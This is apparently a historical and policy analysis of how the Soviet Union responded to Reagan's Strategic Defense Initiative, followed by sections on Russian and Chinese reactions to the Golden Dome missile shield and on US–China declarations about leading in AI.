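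| Anti-satellite moratorium and draft treaty | August 1983 | Coming flight of the American F-15 missile | 5 months ahead of it | Little at first | Andropov and the Foreign Ministry |
| Skif-D laser demonstrator | August 1984 | Energia rocket nearing completion | None | One very large spacecraft | Ministry of General Machine Building |
| Kontakt anti-satellite missile | 27 November 1984 | Second F-15 missile test | 2 weeks | One development project | Ministry of Radio Industry |
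| KGB intelligence order | February 1985 | Reagan's second inaugural address | 3½ weeks | Officers' time | KGB |
| Program to match SDI | 15 July 1985 | SDI's growth from a speech into a funded program | 28 months from the speech | Tens of billions of rubles on paper | The same two ministries |
| Offer at Reykjavik | October 1986 | Prospect of American tests in space | Unclear | Risk of losing missile cuts | Gorbachev |
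| Countermeasures | Ordered 14 October 1986 | Failure at Reykjavik | 2 days to the order, 10 months to approval | Under 1% of the 1985 program for the anti-satellite part | Politburo, then the same two ministries |
| Separating medium-range missiles from SDI | 28 February 1987 | End of the Soviet nuclear test moratorium | Days | Bargaining leverage | Gorbachev, Gromyko and Ligachev |

The journalist Hoffman, in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, is the source for both the KGB order and the cost of the 1985 program. In January 1985 Reagan spoke of a global shield that would "render nuclear weapons obsolete." Three and a half weeks later the KGB told its officers to find out what the Americans were planning, what their tests had achieved, how much they expected to spend, and whether SDI was really a "large-scale disinformation operation" meant to extract concessions. In this case a speech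 probably did prompt a Soviet action, but the KGB ordered only a search for information.

### Two weeks and 28 months

Moscow approved Kontakt two weeks after an American missile test, but approved its program to match SDI 28 months after Reagan's speech. This difference is weak evidence that the Soviet government responded to tests but not to speeches, because it depends on the date from which one starts counting.

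The American anti-satellite missile also began as a stated plan. According to Bateman's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023), President Gerald Ford approved a new anti-satellite program in January 1977, during his last 48 hours in office. Reagan's first space policy, which the White House made public in July 1982, called for deploying such a weapon as soon as possible. The Soviet Kontakt program followed almost 29 months later.

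| American program | From public announcement to Soviet decision | From first concrete step to Soviet decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite missile | 29 months | 10 months after the first flight |
| SDI | 28 months | 9½ months after the first full budget year began |

By this count, the two delays are nearly the same. In both cases, Moscow approved a weapons program more than two years after an announcement but within a year of something more concrete.

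Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when an analyst can choose the starting dates afterwards to make them agree. Other things also changed between 1983 and 1985. The Soviet Union had three leaders. Its next five-year plan was due to begin in 1986, so ministries had good reason to seek approval for large projects in mid-1985. Not every test drew a quick Soviet response. The US Army's interceptor hit a warhead in June 1984, and no known Soviet program followed within weeks. The table also leaves out any American announcements that Moscow ignored.

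The two cases still cast doubt on the claim that the speech panicked Soviet leaders into building weapons, since they waited 28 months before approving the 1985 program. They also cast doubt on the claim that Soviet leaders reacted only to hardware, because SDI had no weapon to deploy when they approved it.

### Fear of a first strike

This explanation accounts for how quickly Andropov protested and how long Soviet diplomats kept repeating his argument. In *Review Essay 124*, on Bateman's book *Weapons in Space*, Savranskaya (2025) adds that many Soviet leaders had lived through the German surprise attack of June 1941, and that some of them saw in SDI the possibility of a "blitzkrieg from space."

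Fear explains the timing of the Soviet response less well. Soviet fear of war peaked in the fall of 1983, but the Military-Industrial Commission had held about 20 meetings in the previous quarter without discussing missile defense. Fear also does not easily explain the contents of the 1985 program. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have started by protecting its missiles, but Moscow did not approve a coordinated program for that until 1987.

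Gorbachev also rejected the most direct way to overwhelm a shield. According to Hoffman, the Kataev papers record a proposal to put 38 warheads on each SS-18 missile, which then carried 10. The drawback was that a first strike would have destroyed 38 warheads with every silo it hit. Hoffman does not give Gorbachev's reason for refusing, but Podvig finds the leadership extremely reluctant to consider any response that froze or enlarged the Soviet missile force. This suggests that Gorbachev wanted cuts more than he feared the shield.

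Fear of a first strike therefore explains what Soviet leaders said and asked for better than what their ministries built.

### Ministries seeking money

A ministry backed every weapons project in the table, and most of the projects were older than SDI. Hoffman writes that some of the projects in the package brought to Gorbachev in 1985 had no clear purpose, had produced no results or were close to being abandoned. The package would have kept the design bureaus fully employed into the late 1980s.

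Intelligence reports helped the ministries justify weapons budgets. Kataev recalled that from 1985 his office received about 10 cables a day on political, military and technical matters, and that 30 to 40 percent of them concerned SDI and missile defense. Many were little more than American press clippings, so a claim that an American official made to a newspaper could reach Moscow as secret intelligence. Soviet analysts were more afraid of underestimating a threat than of exaggerating it, and since nobody could prove that SDI would fail, they reported that it might work.

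But ministries always want money, so this cannot explain why they succeeded in 1985 and lost support in 1987. That depended on Gorbachev's position. Westwick writes that Gorbachev was trying to appease the military and security agencies until early 1986, and that he had more freedom to act only after he had purged the Defense Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in September 1988. The program's approval in 1985 fits the period of appeasement, and its decline fits the start of the purge, though the decline came before he had fully secured his position.

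In a 2013 article, Podvig goes further and argues that Gorbachev asked for limits on SDI largely to restrain his own arms industry, which kept telling him that missile cuts were impossible while SDI continued. This would explain why, at Reykjavik, Gorbachev risked an agreement he badly wanted. It is harder to reconcile with his statement to the Politburo four months later that he needed the SS-20s to delay SDI's deployment. The Soviet program also faded that year without any treaty limit on the American one. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev may have wanted both to restrain his arms industry and to limit SDI for its own sake, but the private record supports the second aim more directly.

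The agencies resisted compromise on SDI longer than the political leaders did. In 1989, Shevardnadze stopped making a strategic arms treaty conditional on SDI without the approval of the five agency heads who normally settled arms control positions. Westwick notes that three of those agencies, the Defense Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, had been the main forces behind the Soviet response.

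### American technology and superpower status

Western analysts at the time put most weight on prestige, according to Westwick. In their account, Soviet leaders believed they had earned equality with the United States in 1945, lost it to the atomic bomb, regained it at great cost, and could now lose it again because of SDI. Some Soviet leaders also felt betrayed. The Soviet Union had pursued missile defense in the 1960s and accepted American arguments against it when signing the ABM Treaty, and then an American president rejected those arguments.

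A government concerned about its status would want whatever its rival had. That fits Kontakt, the Buran shuttle and much of the 1985 program, but not 1987, when Moscow let its copy of SDI decline while the American program continued.

Respect for American technology lasted longer. *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari, 2008) quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalling an early fear that America's "great technological potential" had "scored again." Skeptical scientists could not fully remove this fear, because SDI might produce something useful even if the shield failed. Bateman writes that officials worried SDI might give the rest of the American armed forces better software and sensors. He thinks this worry, along with concern about the Soviet deterrent, kept Gorbachev from separating SDI from the strategic arms talks while Reagan was in office.

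According to Kataev, Soviet specialists saw "a clear discrepancy between the goals and the means" of SDI. They asked why the United States kept funding a missile shield year after year if its best technology could not produce one that worked. Some suspected a bluff, a "Hollywood village of veneer and cardboard." A few thought the program was a disguised subsidy to save American arms companies from bankruptcy and give them a new generation of military technology. Hoffman considers the subsidy theory a misreading by people who assumed arms makers had as much power in Washington as in Moscow.

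This is some of the best evidence that SDI appropriations influenced the Soviet response. In Fearon's terms, the appropriations were sunk costs, and they persuaded Soviet analysts that Washington was serious, although the analysts misjudged its aims.

### Propaganda and bargaining

The cheapest responses in the table are also among the fastest and most public. Western Europeans were already uneasy about American missiles, so Moscow had a receptive audience.

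Bateman connects the August 1983 offers to Reagan's speech more closely than Podvig does. He contrasts Andropov's eagerness with Soviet attitudes in the anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979, and points out that limits on anti-satellite weapons would eventually have limited missile defense too. The head of the Los Alamos laboratory said in 1983 that many of the advanced technologies for the two were "virtually indistinguishable." The Reagan administration concluded that Moscow was trying to stop SDI.

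That conclusion is evidence of what Washington believed, and the Soviet Union had already proposed banning weapons in space in 1981. So Podvig's account of where the offers came from is more convincing. Bateman's argument is more useful for explaining why Moscow stayed interested once SDI existed.

The KGB order and the July 1985 decree were secret, so propaganda aimed at the West cannot explain them. The campaign against SDI was not good bargaining either. Westwick argues that Moscow's fixation on SDI increased American leverage. The more often Soviet negotiators said they needed limits on the program, the more valuable it looked to the Americans.

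### The claim that SDI won the Cold War

Reagan had argued since the 1960s that the Soviet economy could not survive an all-out arms race. Reason's review of Peter Schweizer's *Reagan's War* quotes a 1963 speech in which Reagan predicted that "eventually the enemy gives up the race as a hopeless cause." According to Lazzari, Schweizer's earlier book *Victory* (1994) is the standard statement of the view that Reagan won the Cold War through such a race.

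American Heritage (2020) makes much the same case, describing a coordinated campaign that included aid to the Polish opposition and the Afghan resistance, efforts to lower the price of oil, restrictions on technology exports and a buildup of advanced weapons. Defense Secretary Weinberger called his part in it "economic warfare." The political scientist Andrew Busch also credits Reagan's policies with defeating the Soviet Union. Paul Lettow's 2005 book on Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons treats SDI as sincere, but also as a source of pressure on Moscow.

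Several former Soviet officials said that American policy hastened the Soviet collapse. The KGB general Oleg Kalugin called American policy in the 1980s "a catalyst for the collapse of the Soviet Union," and Alexander Bessmertnykh, a former foreign minister, said that programs such as SDI had accelerated the decline. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired a parliamentary committee on foreign relations, told an American, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." Busch quotes Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist on international security, as saying that 99 percent of Russians believed SDI had won the Cold War for the United States.

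These witnesses deserve attention because they were conceding a point to a former enemy. But Kalugin was speaking of American policy in general and Lukin of the whole defense effort, so neither remark separates out the effect of SDI. Trofimenko's figure was rhetorical and did not come from a poll. None of the quoted remarks identifies a decision that SDI forced on Moscow or an amount that Moscow had to spend because of it.

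Lazzari separates two versions of the economic argument. In one, the Soviet Union spent heavily to match SDI and gave up. In the other, it never spent the money, but its leaders made concessions because they knew they could not afford to compete.

### What Moscow spent

If the first version were right, Soviet military spending should have risen faster after 1983. American intelligence found no such rise. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* puts growth at 4 to 5 percent a year from 1967 to 1977, after inflation. The CIA (1981) expected growth to continue at about 4 percent a year through 1985. But by 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that growth had slowed as early as 1974, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported a rate of 2 percent a year. For 1988 the two agencies estimated 3 percent, which Air &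 Space Forces Magazine described as about the usual rate.

Soviet military spending was certainly a heavy burden, although nobody knew its exact size. In the mid-1980s the CIA put it at about 14 percent of national output, twice the American share, and said it had been roughly constant since 1965. The 1986 estimate was 15 to 17 percent. Papers Past's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* gives a range of 10 to 15 percent from scholars working with SIPRI, a Swedish-funded research institute. In 1989 Gorbachev admitted to 9 percent, while the Soviet defense minister was still claiming 3 percent.

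Every estimate of the Soviet military burden except the official 3 percent is well above the American figure, and the burden was long-standing. It could rise as a share of output without any new program, because military spending was growing faster than the sluggish economy.

These totals are too rough to exclude a modest effect from SDI. An extra billion rubles a year would have been less than 2 percent of the 53 to 58 billion that the CIA estimated Moscow spent in 1977. The 1985 program was larger on paper. If "tens of billions" meant 30 billion rubles over five years, it would have cost 6 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the 1977 total. That would have been a serious burden if all the money had been new, but Podvig argues that very little of it was and that most of the projects never got beyond paper studies.

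Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, reaches a similar conclusion about Reagan's whole military buildup. The Soviet Union never increased its spending to match the buildup, and he thinks the effect was on Soviet leaders' beliefs instead. In the 1970s they believed that military, economic and political trends favored socialism. Renewed American strength discredited that belief and made it easier for someone like Gorbachev to propose a different course.

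### Fear of a race that Moscow would lose

The second version of the economic argument has better evidence. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because it was at the limit of its capabilities. Savranskaya adds that he knew how far behind his country was in the computers that space weapons required.

Podvig disagrees, arguing that the cost of the arms race was a minor concern for the leadership in 1986. He finds that shifting resources to civilian use did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988. His evidence comes largely from notes of meetings in the Central Committee's defense industry department, whose members had little reason to complain that weapons cost too much. Gorbachev's statements to the Politburo are better evidence of his own motives.

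So expense was one reason Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but this does not show that SDI forced him to make concessions. At Reykjavik he refused to make them without limits on the program. He dropped that condition for medium-range missiles in February 1987, when his government was becoming less worried about SDI. According to Westwick, Gorbachev told Reagan that December to go ahead and deploy his system if he wished, saying "I think you're wasting money." Bateman concludes that Gorbachev acted largely to curb the arms race as part of his economic reforms, and that pressure from SDI was "not a significant factor."

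Other historians also look for the causes mainly inside the Soviet Union. Raymond Garthoff's *The Great Transition* (1994) credits Gorbachev with ending the conflict. Matthew Evangelista emphasizes contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, and reports Sagdeev's opinion that SDI had "absolute zero influence" on Soviet reforms. Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000) credits Sakharov with dispelling the fear of SDI. Westwick dismisses this as mythology because Soviet opposition continued for two more years.

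Podvig goes further than the others and argues that SDI made the confrontation harder to end, because it strengthened the people in Moscow who profited from the arms race. There is good evidence that SDI delayed cuts in long-range missiles, which Soviet negotiators tied to the program until September 1989. It is much less certain that SDI prolonged the Cold War as a whole, since an agreement on strategic arms faced other obstacles.

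Lazzari takes a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. He regards SDI as a secondary factor that gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate, and thinks Gorbachev would probably have sought an end to the Cold War without it. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) similarly calls Reagan Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner." Lazzari's case depends partly on dating the end of the Cold War to the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which Gorbachev signed without getting any limits on SDI. The connection between SDI and the end of the Cold War is longer and weaker if the end is dated to the revolutions of 1989 or the Soviet collapse of 1991.

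### The limits of the evidence

The Kataev papers have changed this debate more than any other source, but they are one official's collection. They document the defense industry well but not what Gorbachev said to his closest colleagues. Podvig's account of the 1985 program relies partly on a memo that officials prepared after the United States questioned Soviet compliance with arms treaties. Such a memo would concentrate on the projects Americans had asked about.

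Hoffman and Podvig agree on most points, but they drew on the same collection, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Podvig thanks Hoffman for discovering the collection, and Hoffman thanks Podvig for explaining the weapons programs in it. Some of the most vivid material, including the "Hollywood village," comes from an undated retrospective essay by Kataev, so it has the weaknesses of a memoir.

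Soviet memoirs are obviously biased in two directions. Podvig observes that former officials usually insist they saw through SDI early and never changed policy because of it, then admit that it seriously worried them. By contrast, *Cold War Termination* notes that Reagan, Weinberger, Shultz and other American officials gave themselves the credit in their early accounts. Bateman avoids some of this bias by using declassified documents, but Savranskaya thinks he could have examined the Soviet side in more depth. Bateman's explanation of why Gorbachev changed course in 1987 is therefore less secure than his account of American policy.

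The largest gap in the evidence is the discussion before the July 1985 decree. A record of it might show whether Gorbachev approved the program out of fear, to please the ministries, or because refusing seemed riskier than agreeing.

### Words, money and existing plans

Reagan's speeches were enough to prompt Soviet protests, a scientific review and an order to spies, all of which were inexpensive and easy to drop. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev demanded limits on SDI, though the program had no weapon to deploy. This was a far riskier response because it jeopardized deep missile cuts. By then, however, he was reacting to more than speeches. Congress had appropriated $4.2 billion for SDI over two years, and Reagan was refusing to rule out tests in space.

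Soviet officials needed more than an announcement to decide on new weapons. Kontakt came after flights of an American missile. The 1985 program came after SDI had an office and a budget, and the 1987 countermeasures drew on detailed knowledge of American designs. In both 1985 and 1987, SDI gave officials a reason to combine and speed up projects, most of which already existed.

Much of the rest would probably have happened without Reagan's speech. Bateman (2024), in *An Author Responds to a Review of His Book*, places SDI within a change in the military uses of space that began in the 1970s. The Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons less than a year after American and Soviet crews met in orbit in 1975, and it began Skif in 1976. The new Moscow missile defense, the Energia rocket and the modernization of Soviet missiles did not depend on the speech either. The most likely exceptions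 are Naryad-V and Kamin, the two anti-satellite projects that were new in 1985.

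## Russian and Chinese reactions to Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a week after returning to office, President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States. He first called it the Iron Dome for America, after an Israeli system that stops short-range rockets, and later renamed it Golden Dome. He gave the Pentagon 60 days to submit a design that could stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. He also asked for orbiting interceptors to hit missiles during the boost phase. Trump's order was more specific than Reagan's speech, in which he named no weapon. But like Reagan, Trump announced the goal before he had a design or the money to build it.

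### Plans, money and tests

On 20 May 2025, Trump announced that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and take three years. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, reports that two weeks earlier the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that orbiting interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. The office based its estimate on older plans for stopping one or two North Korean missiles, so a shield against Russia would cost more. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said of the higher figure that he had "never seen an early estimate that was too high."

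The estimates have since grown. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at $185 billion, while the budget office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon now applies Trump's three-year deadline only to a first working capability, which it wants by the summer of 2028, and wants the full system in 2035.

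Congress provided nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome in July 2025, less than six months after the order. That is about a third of the $29.5 billion SDI received over nine years, after adjusting for inflation. SDI's first full budget year began eighteen months after Reagan's speech, so a Russian or Chinese official who waits for appropriations before taking an American program seriously had reason to take Golden Dome seriously much earlier than with SDI.

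The next appropriation is less certain. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion, but it sought all but $398 million through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In November 2026 Senate appropriators instead proposed $9.8 billion in ordinary funding. That is 56 percent of the request, a smaller share than Congress granted SDI in any year from 1985 to 1993. Trump's own party leads the committee (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee says it supports the program but thinks relying on one-time money threatens it. A rival might see a smaller sum in the regular budget as a more lasting commitment.

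The Space Force has awarded the first contracts for prototype interceptors in orbit but kept the winners' names secret, according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome*. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the two companies had finished important ground tests by August 2026. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) adds that the early tests included sending sensor data to an interceptor and checking its engine, and that Guetlein said on 11 August that the companies would test in space next.

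The fleet does not exist. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) gives a number of the same order of magnitude as the 2,800 in the earlier worked example for a fast-burning missile.

Outsiders know little about how well the system works. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about it (Novelly 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November 2026 that the command system had passed its tests "with flying colors," but officials have released few details. Foreign analysts therefore must rely heavily on the budget and the president's claims.

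According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026), the program's managers have also set a narrower aim for the first phase, which is to deter a limited attack by a rogue state and a strike meant to kill American leaders. SDI's managers likewise settled on a first phase that could stop only part of a Soviet attack.

### What Moscow and Beijing said

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) contains the most detailed objection to the program. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued it in Moscow on 8 May 2025, more than three months after Trump's order but twelve days before he announced the program's price and schedule. They called the program "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms.

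Russia and China mainly argued, as Andropov had in 1983, that American defenses could stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike" after a first strike. They added that the first strike might rely partly or entirely on precise conventional weapons, which Andropov had not mentioned. They also objected to interceptors in orbit and to weapons that destroy missiles before launch. As in 1983, they could make these objections without knowing whether the defenses would work.

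Xi and Putin also proposed talks on a treaty against weapons in space, which their governments had first drafted in 2008, and promoted a pledge not to be the first to put weapons there. The pledge would require them to give up little, as did Andropov's moratorium when he announced it. It does not cover missiles launched from the ground, which both countries have used to destroy satellites.

Liang compares the 2025 text with a joint statement from June 2019, in which the two governments made a similar but much shorter complaint about American missile defense. The objection therefore predates Trump's order, though the order probably explains the added detail.

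Xi and Putin repeated their criticism of Golden Dome on 20 May 2026, a week after Xi hosted Trump in Beijing, in a joint statement quoted by Wang in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. They also criticized Washington for letting New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expire that February, according to The News' *Russia China in warning over return to law of the jungle*.

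Neither leader has since treated the shield as Gorbachev treated SDI at Reykjavik. On 19 November 2026 they met Trump in Shenzhen and signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, a line Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts. Xi and Putin evidently did not make limits on Golden Dome a condition for signing, but the declaration committed nobody to cut weapons, so they had few concessions to withhold.

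### American weapons already in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces. No American official had acknowledged such weapons before, according to CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026).

Meink did not identify the weapons. In *U.S. Weapons in Orbit*, West (2026) explains that "space control" covers both attacking and defending satellites. West adds that some analysts suspect the weapons are jammers, which interfere with satellites without destroying them. Officials have not described the weapons as interceptors for Golden Dome. They are probably legal, because the Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

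Russia and China protested the next day. Maria Zakharova of the Russian Foreign Ministry accused Washington of ignoring the "catastrophic consequences for humanity" of a war in orbit. The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026) also reports that she planned to present resolutions at the United Nations in October. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry urged Washington to stop its military buildup in space and to uphold stability "with concrete actions," according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026).

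Unlike SDI, which was announced years before any hardware existed, these weapons were already in orbit when they were announced. Russia and China track satellites and may already have suspected what these were. Their protests on 15 September were reactions to Meink's statement, but any military response to the weapons could have started earlier, when their intelligence services first noticed them.

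### What Russia and China have built

Sputnik Mundo's *Armamento de Rusia de más reciente desarrollo* (2025) presents Russia's new strategic weapons as a response to challenges to its security. The first weapon it lists is Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile unrelated to the anti-satellite project of the same name. Russia reported a long test flight of the missile on 21 October 2025 and a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, a week later.

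Both projects predate Golden Dome. Putin presented them publicly in March 2018 and justified them as a response to American missile defense after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The order might have made him more eager to test them or to publicize the tests. But he was also in a dispute with Trump over Ukraine, and Trump had imposed sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies on 22 October.

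In August 2026 the Russian commentator Igor Korotchenko told the news service Vesti that Russia is testing the Burevestnik cruise missile, which flies low and is hard to see, because Golden Dome is meant mainly to intercept missiles from low orbit. His reasoning about the interceptors is sound, because a cruise missile has no long boost phase. But he edits a defense magazine and was not speaking for the government, and he was giving a new reason for a weapon that was at least eight years old.

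China displayed several new long-range missiles at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, seven months after Trump's order, which was too little time to have developed them. China's wider nuclear buildup also began before the order. Researchers found large fields of new missile silos in satellite photographs in 2021, and in December 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030.

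Neither Russia nor China seems to be copying Golden Dome. Liang found that neither had announced plans for a large national defense against long-range missiles. Russia has a local system around Moscow, and China has tested its Dongneng-3 interceptor against an intermediate-range target.

The lack of a visible new program is weak evidence that none exists. The Soviet Union approved its program to match SDI in 1985, 28 months after Reagan's speech, and the same interval after Trump's order ends in May 2027. Moscow kept the 1985 decree secret, and historians could reconstruct it only from Kataev's papers. If Russia or China approved a similar program in 2026, outsiders might not know for years.

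### What has changed since the 1980s

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, so it can now legally test and deploy interceptors in space. Gorbachev could ask Reagan to abide by the treaty, but Xi and Putin have to ask for a new commitment.

Launching satellites is much cheaper than it was in 1983. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in May 2025 that cheaper launches had cut its cost estimates for orbiting interceptors by about 35 to 40 percent. SpaceX already operates thousands of communications satellites, so a fleet of thousands of interceptors is easier to imagine now.

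That does not mean the shield would pass Nitze's test of cost-effectiveness at the margin. A rough calculation uses the budget office's lowest figure:

1. Stopping two missiles launched together costs $161 billion over 20 years, or about $80 billion per missile.
2. Suppose that one more long-range missile costs the attacker $200 million.
3. The defender then pays about 400 times as much as the attacker.

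The true ratio would be lower, since the defender pays for development only once and the same satellites could stop a missile or two from each of several distant bases. But even if the ratio fell tenfold, the defender would still pay 40 times as much as the attacker. Senator Angus King made the same objection in May 2025, when he told Pentagon officials that the "economics don't work" against hundreds or thousands of missiles. The objection is weaker for the limited attack that the first phase is meant to stop.

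A modest shield threatens China more than Russia because China's arsenal is smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shield can stop 100 warheads and that an American first strike destroys 90 percent of either country's arsenal. A country with 1,500 warheads has 150 left, and 50 get through. A country with 400 has 40 left, and none get through. The smaller country would need more than 1,000 warheads for any to get through. Beijing has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and a shield gives it another reason not to accept limits.

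Russia is better prepared to counter Golden Dome than the Soviet Union was to counter SDI. In 1983 Moscow had only ideas for defeating a space-based defense. Russia now has the Avangard glider in service, although the rocket that launches it is still vulnerable to interceptors in orbit. The Poseidon torpedo travels underwater, where no missile defense can reach it.

### Dissuasion or a larger buildup

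American officials mostly defend these programs as deterrence, meaning that a rival who doubts an attack will succeed is less likely to try one. Dinner (2026) reports this as the aim of the orbital weapons in *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*. Even an imperfect shield can deter, because an enemy that cannot be sure a few missiles will kill the president would have to fire many more, which would look like the start of a full nuclear war.

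Dissuasion is more ambitious, since it means convincing a rival that building more missiles is a waste of money. SDI did not dissuade Moscow, and the cost calculation suggests that Russia and China would have good reason to add missiles now.

Supporters of the shield can reply that American restraint did not prevent the buildup either. China began building its silo fields when the United States had only 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, to defend its territory against long-range missiles. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, likewise says that Russian and Chinese advances led the United States to disclose that it has weapons in orbit (Novelly, 2026, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*). But Chinese planners may have been preparing for a larger American defense than the one they could see, as Soviet planners did.

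In an analysis cited in The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua warned that the American push into orbit risked a "security dilemma" in which other countries would strengthen their own anti-satellite forces and Washington would then treat these as new threats. The article also quotes the Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping, who said other countries "may be forced to respond." Such warnings are useful to Beijing because they blame Washington for China's own weapons. According to Novelly's *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (2026), some outside experts also thought the disclosure might lead China and Russia to act more openly.

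The Pentagon's December 2024 forecast that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 predates Trump's order, so it offers a partial check on Golden Dome's effect. If China has far more than 1,000 by then, Golden Dome will be one plausible reason, along with the end of New START and the dispute over Taiwan. If it has about 1,000, Golden Dome will probably have had little effect on the size of its arsenal, though it could still have affected what kinds of missiles China built.

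## Declared AI supremacy goals and rival responses

Governments have also announced that they intend to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). China did so in 2017, and American officials have done so repeatedly since 2024. *Star Wars Syndrome* (Sen and Pradhan, 2025) directly compares one American AI project with SDI. Fearon, the political scientist who wrote about costly signals, uses Reagan's shield as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Most other parallels between SDI and AI are inferences from the Soviet record, not claims by people who write about AI.

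A government can try to lead in AI generally, by having the best companies and the widest use, or it can race to build one decisive system. Writers usually call that system artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it would match people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence if it would far exceed them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States can keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

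### What the two governments declared

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that American technology and defense circles noticed immediately. The following year Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data and warned that the United States would fall behind China if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

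China made the first big announcement in the AI rivalry. American companies used it to try to avoid regulation, much as Soviet ministries had used SDI to seek money for their projects.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman noted that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

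*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he quickly cancelled a requirement that AI companies report on safety, then told officials to change policies that might hold back AI. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race." GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes Trump's statement in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power." In November he launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

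The declarations continued in 2026. In February Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June the White House described Trump as the most forward-leaning president on innovation in American history in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Trump declared in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

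Later that month he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their agreement, which included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that the two sides were to meet for the dialogue by November.

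The American text used the name "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses the new one for AI of every kind. China's Foreign Ministry treated this as a choice of wording, though a foreign analyst could easily have read it as an official commitment to build superintelligence. The ministry's spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Chinese text said "AI."

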